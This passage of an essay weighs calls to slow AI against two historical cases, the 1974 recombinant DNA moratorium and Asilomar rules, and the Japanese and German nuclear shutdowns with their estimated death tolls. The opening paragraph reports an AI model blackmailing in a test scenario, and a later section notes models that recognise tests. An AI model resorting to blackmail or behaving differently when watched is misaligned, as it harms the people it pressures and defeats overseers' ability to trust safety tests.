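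Developers can also overestimate how well this method works. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of situations much like their blackmail test, in which the AI behaved well. Bad behaviour on the test fell from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the examples included the AI's ethical reasoning. But training so close to the test didn't improve the model's results as much on a broader check of its behaviour. Training on far less text, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same low rate and better results on the broader check. Developers who add good examples therefore need to test the model on situations unlike those in the examples.

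## Two older technologies: recombinant DNA and nuclear power

Nobody yet knows how AI will turn out, so people arguing about the warnings often compare it to technologies that frightened people decades ago. Advocates of caution tend to cite recombinant DNA, because biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and the field later flourished. People who think fear does harm tend to cite nuclear power, which several countries gave up at a cost that economists have since tried to measure.

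### The biologists' halt

Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides.

The alarm about recombinant DNA began among the scientists doing the research. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He described the plan that summer at a course in Sicily, where about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing its hazards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg would have used the bacterium *E. coli*, which commonly lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that an escaped strain might spread a tumour virus, and Berg put off the part of the experiment that involved the bacterium.

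On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria didn't already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The scientists also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

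The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. The halt was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Several signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped invent the technique, so they were asking to halt their own work too.

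Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months for most of the work, a month longer than the AI pause that the 2023 open letter requested.

### Containment matched to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether the halt should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of safeguards.

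| Risk | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess and expect to be very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more dangerous than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | A real chance of making something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
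| High | Possible severe harm to laboratory staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

They still ruled out some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product.

Participants realised that they could weaken the bacteria by breeding strains that would hardly survive outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". If a careless researcher spilled a flask, the bacteria would probably die. The halt had given people a reason to look for a technical solution, and they found a promising one within months.

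The organisers called their risk categories "interim assignments", to be moved up or down with experience. They wanted the strictest protection at the start, and they listed what nobody yet knew, including how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

### Cambridge and the later loosening

In June 1976 the NIH published guidelines modelled on the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, as most American biologists did, but not private companies.

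That summer, Harvard's plan for a moderate-risk laboratory set off a public fight in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard scientists opposed the plan, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, spoke of monsters. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, and the council wrote those rules into law in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology.

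In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. In 1979, researchers tested one of the original fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began loosening its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them. Human insulin made by recombinant bacteria went on sale in 1982.

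If the danger was so small, the alarm of 1974 may have been false. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later thought it had been a mistake. Some had complained about the drawbacks of caution even earlier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale telling a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants, and that anyone who hoped to control cancer should "accept some risk".

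But nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small, and finding out didn't delay research much. Most researchers lost about seven months, and some lost a few years on particular experiments. Without the halt, they might have lost more time if other cities had reacted as Cambridge did and had no national guidelines to adopt. This is speculation, though the Cambridge board did base its recommendation on the NIH's rules.

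### What the scientists kept off the agenda

Critics of Asilomar usually say that its organisers treated a public question as a technical one. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, people were already asking whether it was ethical to move genes between species and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of humans. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a press so full of such worries by 1973 that the journal *Medical World News* promised "No Brave New World". The conference's summary statement hardly mentions these concerns and deals with pipettes, airlocks and strains of bacteria.

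Biological weapons were another gap. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have explained the threat. The omission was serious because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop them using genetic engineering, which a voluntary halt among scientists who published their work could not affect.

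The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists agree in a few days, since they could test whether a bacterium survives in sewage but not whether humans should alter their own genes. But it also gave the public little say until a city council demanded more. The Cambridge residents then reached almost the same conclusion as the experts, which suggests that the organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought.

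### Public fear after three meltdowns

Most of the fear of nuclear power came from accidents. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned in the open air, spreading radioactive fallout across much of Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and several reactors melted down.

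In Italy, opposition to nuclear power grew after Three Mile Island. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes how fear of nuclear weapons added to this opposition in the early 1980s, when the film *The Day After* came out and NATO was preparing to put missiles in Sicily. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums the year after Chernobyl, and Italy closed its plants. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that people in parts of Sweden with more Chernobyl fallout became more likely to vote Green. Resistance to nuclear energy grew there mainly among people who followed the local news closely.

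Fear of nuclear power was useful to the fossil-fuel industry. In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report that growth in the number of reactors dropped after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. They also report that American fossil-fuel companies gave more to candidates for Congress after the accident, and that politicians who received this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that relied more on fossil-fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power, but didn't talk more about public safety in general.

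Critics of AI warnings make a similar accusation when they talk about regulatory capture. In this case, researchers have some evidence for the accusation, although the people who used the fear were selling a product that competed with the feared one.

### The deaths in Japan

Before the Fukushima accident, nuclear plants produced about 30 per cent of Japan's electricity. Fourteen months after it, they produced none. Power companies burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, and household electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent.

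Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, estimated how many people died as a result. Their method depends on differences between regions. Hokkaido had got 44 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power and Okinawa none, so the national shutdown raised prices by very different amounts and at different times. They compared prices, electricity spending, hourly temperatures and deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014.

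They found that a 10 per cent price rise cut household electricity use by about 3 per cent, and by more in winter, when most Japanese homes heat with electricity. Cold weather kills people, mainly through heart disease and strokes, and hours below freezing killed more people when electricity cost more. Prices had no detectable effect on deaths at milder temperatures, as one would expect if cold homes were the cause.

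Neidell and colleagues put the toll at 320 extra deaths a year in those cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be

1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths.

For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths caused by the evacuation.

The researchers conclude that the higher prices killed more people than the accident did. That conclusion depends on extrapolating from 21 cities to the whole country, because the 1,280 deaths estimated in those cities are slightly fewer than the accident's 130 plus 1,232. The extrapolation assumes that people elsewhere faced similar temperatures and responded to prices in the same way. Northern towns are colder than most of the cities in the study, but more of their homes burn kerosene, so the national estimate could be too low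 or too high.

The evacuation deaths are also hard to classify. Radiation didn't kill those people, and some of them might have lived if officials had moved fewer frail patients. Attributing their deaths to fear instead of the accident makes the gap between the two death tolls much wider. But the estimate leaves out any reduction in the chance of another meltdown due to the shutdown.

### Germany's phase-out

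Germany had planned since about 2000 to close its reactors by 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newest ones, then reversed that decision after Fukushima, when about 250,000 people protested. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed in 2011, and the last three closed in April 2023.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated the cost by modelling what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of demand, fuel prices, renewable output and each power plant's output, then used it to predict every plant's output with and without the closures.

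The difference came mostly from coal and imports. In an earlier version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated that nuclear output fell by 53 terawatt-hours a year on average, while output from hard coal rose by 28.5, net imports by 10 and gas by 8. Burning more coal put more soot, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides into the air. The researchers estimated that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

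The 2020 version put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, and the published one at €3 billion to €8 billion. Much of the uncertainty comes from how to value a death. Valuing each life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million lowers the 2020 estimate from $12.2 billion to $6.4 billion. Measuring pollution near the plants, instead of calculating it from their reported emissions, roughly halves the estimated damage from deaths. If the closures led Germany to build more wind and solar power, as their supporters hoped, the 2020 estimate falls only to $10.4 billion.

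The closures did reduce the risk of an accident, so the study asks how likely one would have to be to justify them. Suppose the closures brought the end of nuclear power forward by ten years, so that their effects lasted from 2011 to 2032, and that an accident would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate for Fukushima. Using the published range, and treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity, the closures pay for themselves only if the chance of an accident over those 21 years is at least

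21 × 3 ÷ 750 ≈ 8 per cent, or 21 × 8 ÷ 750 ≈ 22 per cent with the higher cost.

The real chance was probably far lower. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents cited by Jarvis and colleagues, estimates a 50 per cent chance of a Fukushima-sized event somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors. If they were as risky as the average, the chance of such an accident in Germany over 21 years was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. Even with the lowest estimate of the closures' cost and the highest estimate of the risk, an accident would have to do about $6.5 trillion of damage for the closures to be worth their cost.

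A 2015 survey still found 81 per cent of Germans in favour. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular chimney. Cass Sunstein's complaint that precaution overlooks the risks of the alternative fits this case well.

### What fear didn't do, and what it did well

Fear doesn't fully explain the decline of nuclear power, because reactors were also becoming much more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined five decades of American data. American plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241 per cent more than planned. Costs were rising both before and after the Three Mile Island accident. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the construction cost per unit of new capacity rose about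 2.15-fold, although engineers had expected it to fall.

Most of the rise in nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering services and supervising workers on site. Safety rules were partly responsible, because builders had to redo work when the rules changed during construction. Poor planning and falling productivity also contributed, and some of the rules followed accidents. The Cato Institute, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, cites a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama as an example and says nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

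Researchers also disagree about which accident mattered most in the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues say the long break in construction began with Three Mile Island, while Makarin and colleagues say American nuclear power kept growing until Chernobyl. Both can be right, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s but were still finishing those they had started.

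The accidents did make reactors safer. After Chernobyl, engineers upgraded the other reactors of the same design, and the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its safety rules. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008), written before Fukushima, credits the stricter requirements that followed the accidents with an excellent safety record, but also blames them for slow, unpredictable licensing.

Fear also made nuclear power less safe in one respect. Makarin and colleagues found that when democracies stopped building reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and older plants had more accidents. The researchers estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution. They warn against taking that number literally, and they couldn't estimate how many lives the slowdown saved by preventing meltdowns.

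### Why one fear cost more than the other

A pause does less harm when people can easily do without what is paused, and this was probably the biggest difference between the two cases. Biologists who put off an experiment did a different one, and nobody died because of the delay. When Japan and Germany switched off reactors, people still needed electricity, so they burned more coal and gas or heated their homes less.

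Who raised the alarm also mattered. Berg and his colleagues understood the experiments, could stop doing them, and wanted to start again, so they had good reason to design a temporary halt. Many opponents of nuclear power wanted to end it permanently. Evidence of safer reactors gave them no reason to change their minds, and fossil-fuel companies had a reason to keep the fear going.

The 1974 letter included a condition for ending the halt, but such a condition isn't enough on its own because meeting it takes time. Japan's shutdown had one too, since reactors could restart once they met new safety rules. But the first didn't restart under those rules until August 2015, after the cold winters of 2012 to 2014. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* counted only nine restarts by 2019.

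Biologists could also test their fears within months by feeding altered bacteria to mice, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the results came in. Running a reactor for a year can't show whether it has a one-in-10,000 chance of melting down. With so little new evidence, nuclear rules mostly got stricter after each accident and were seldom relaxed.

These explanations fit both cases, but we can't tell from two cases which difference mattered most. The biologists were also lucky. If the mice had developed tumours, people would now cite Asilomar as the meeting that let a dangerous technology go ahead.

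### Where the comparison with recombinant DNA fails

In 1975 the Asilomar organisers wrote that recombinant DNA had no practical application yet. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, opened the following year. The scientists who agreed to wait were giving up priority over a discovery, which matters a great deal to scientists, but they had no shareholders and no products to withdraw, whereas AI companies have both. Anthropic considered a six-week delay in training a model significant enough to announce in 2026.

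Most American biologists also depended on one funder, which could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. No single organisation has similar power over frontier AI. There are few developers because training costs so much, but they answer to different investors and to at least two rival governments. Asilomar shows how open, publicly funded scientists can restrain themselves, but the Soviet weapons programme is a better guide to what a determined rival may do meanwhile.

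Containment is also harder to copy for AI. Biologists could use bacteria that died outside the laboratory, whereas AI companies make money by releasing their models. Good test results are also weaker evidence of safety for AI, because some models show signs of recognising tests, while a bacterium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. And findings about *E. coli* applied to thousands of later experiments, but the harmlessness of one AI model is only weak evidence that a more capable one will be safe.

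An important similarity between recombinant DNA and AI is that a mistake might be impossible to reverse. A germ can't be recalled once it spreads, and neither can a model once people have copied it. The biologists stopped for this reason before there was any evidence of harm, and that was reasonable even though the harm never came.

### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

The measured harm from leaving nuclear power comes largely from shutting down plants that people relied on. Most proposals to slow AI, including the 2023 pause letter, would leave existing models in use and delay stronger ones. That is more like not building new reactors, which can also do harm, as the estimates for Chernobyl suggest. But the harm from delaying AI would be that cures or wealth arrive late. There is no obvious equivalent of coal, a more harmful substitute that people would have to use more of while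 they waited.

Pausing AI development may lead people to use a more dangerous substitute, as closing reactors did when coal replaced nuclear power. If careful companies stopped and reckless ones continued, people would use the reckless companies' models instead. Whether that would happen depends on who joins the pause. The nuclear record offers little evidence on this, because a country that closes its reactors doesn't usually make its neighbours' reactors more dangerous.

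Reactors are also much easier to govern than AI models. A plant takes years to build, stays where it is, and needs a licence. Someone who steals a finished model can copy it in hours and run it on rented computers in another country.

The calculation for Germany can't be applied to AI if AI could cause extinction. It works for nuclear power because people can estimate the loss from even a terrible accident and recover from it. If the loss were a thousand times larger than $750 billion, the chance needed to justify the closures would fall from between 8 and 22 per cent to between 0.008 and 0.022 per cent. People can also estimate the chance of a meltdown from decades of records from hundreds of reactors. No such records exist for the loss of control over a superintelligence, and engineers can't improve the design after the first accident if nobody survives it.

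Nuclear power is a much better guide to smaller AI accidents, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals' computers for a week. People would survive to investigate and write new rules. They would also be frightened, but the record from Japan and Germany suggests they should check what would replace a system before switching it off.
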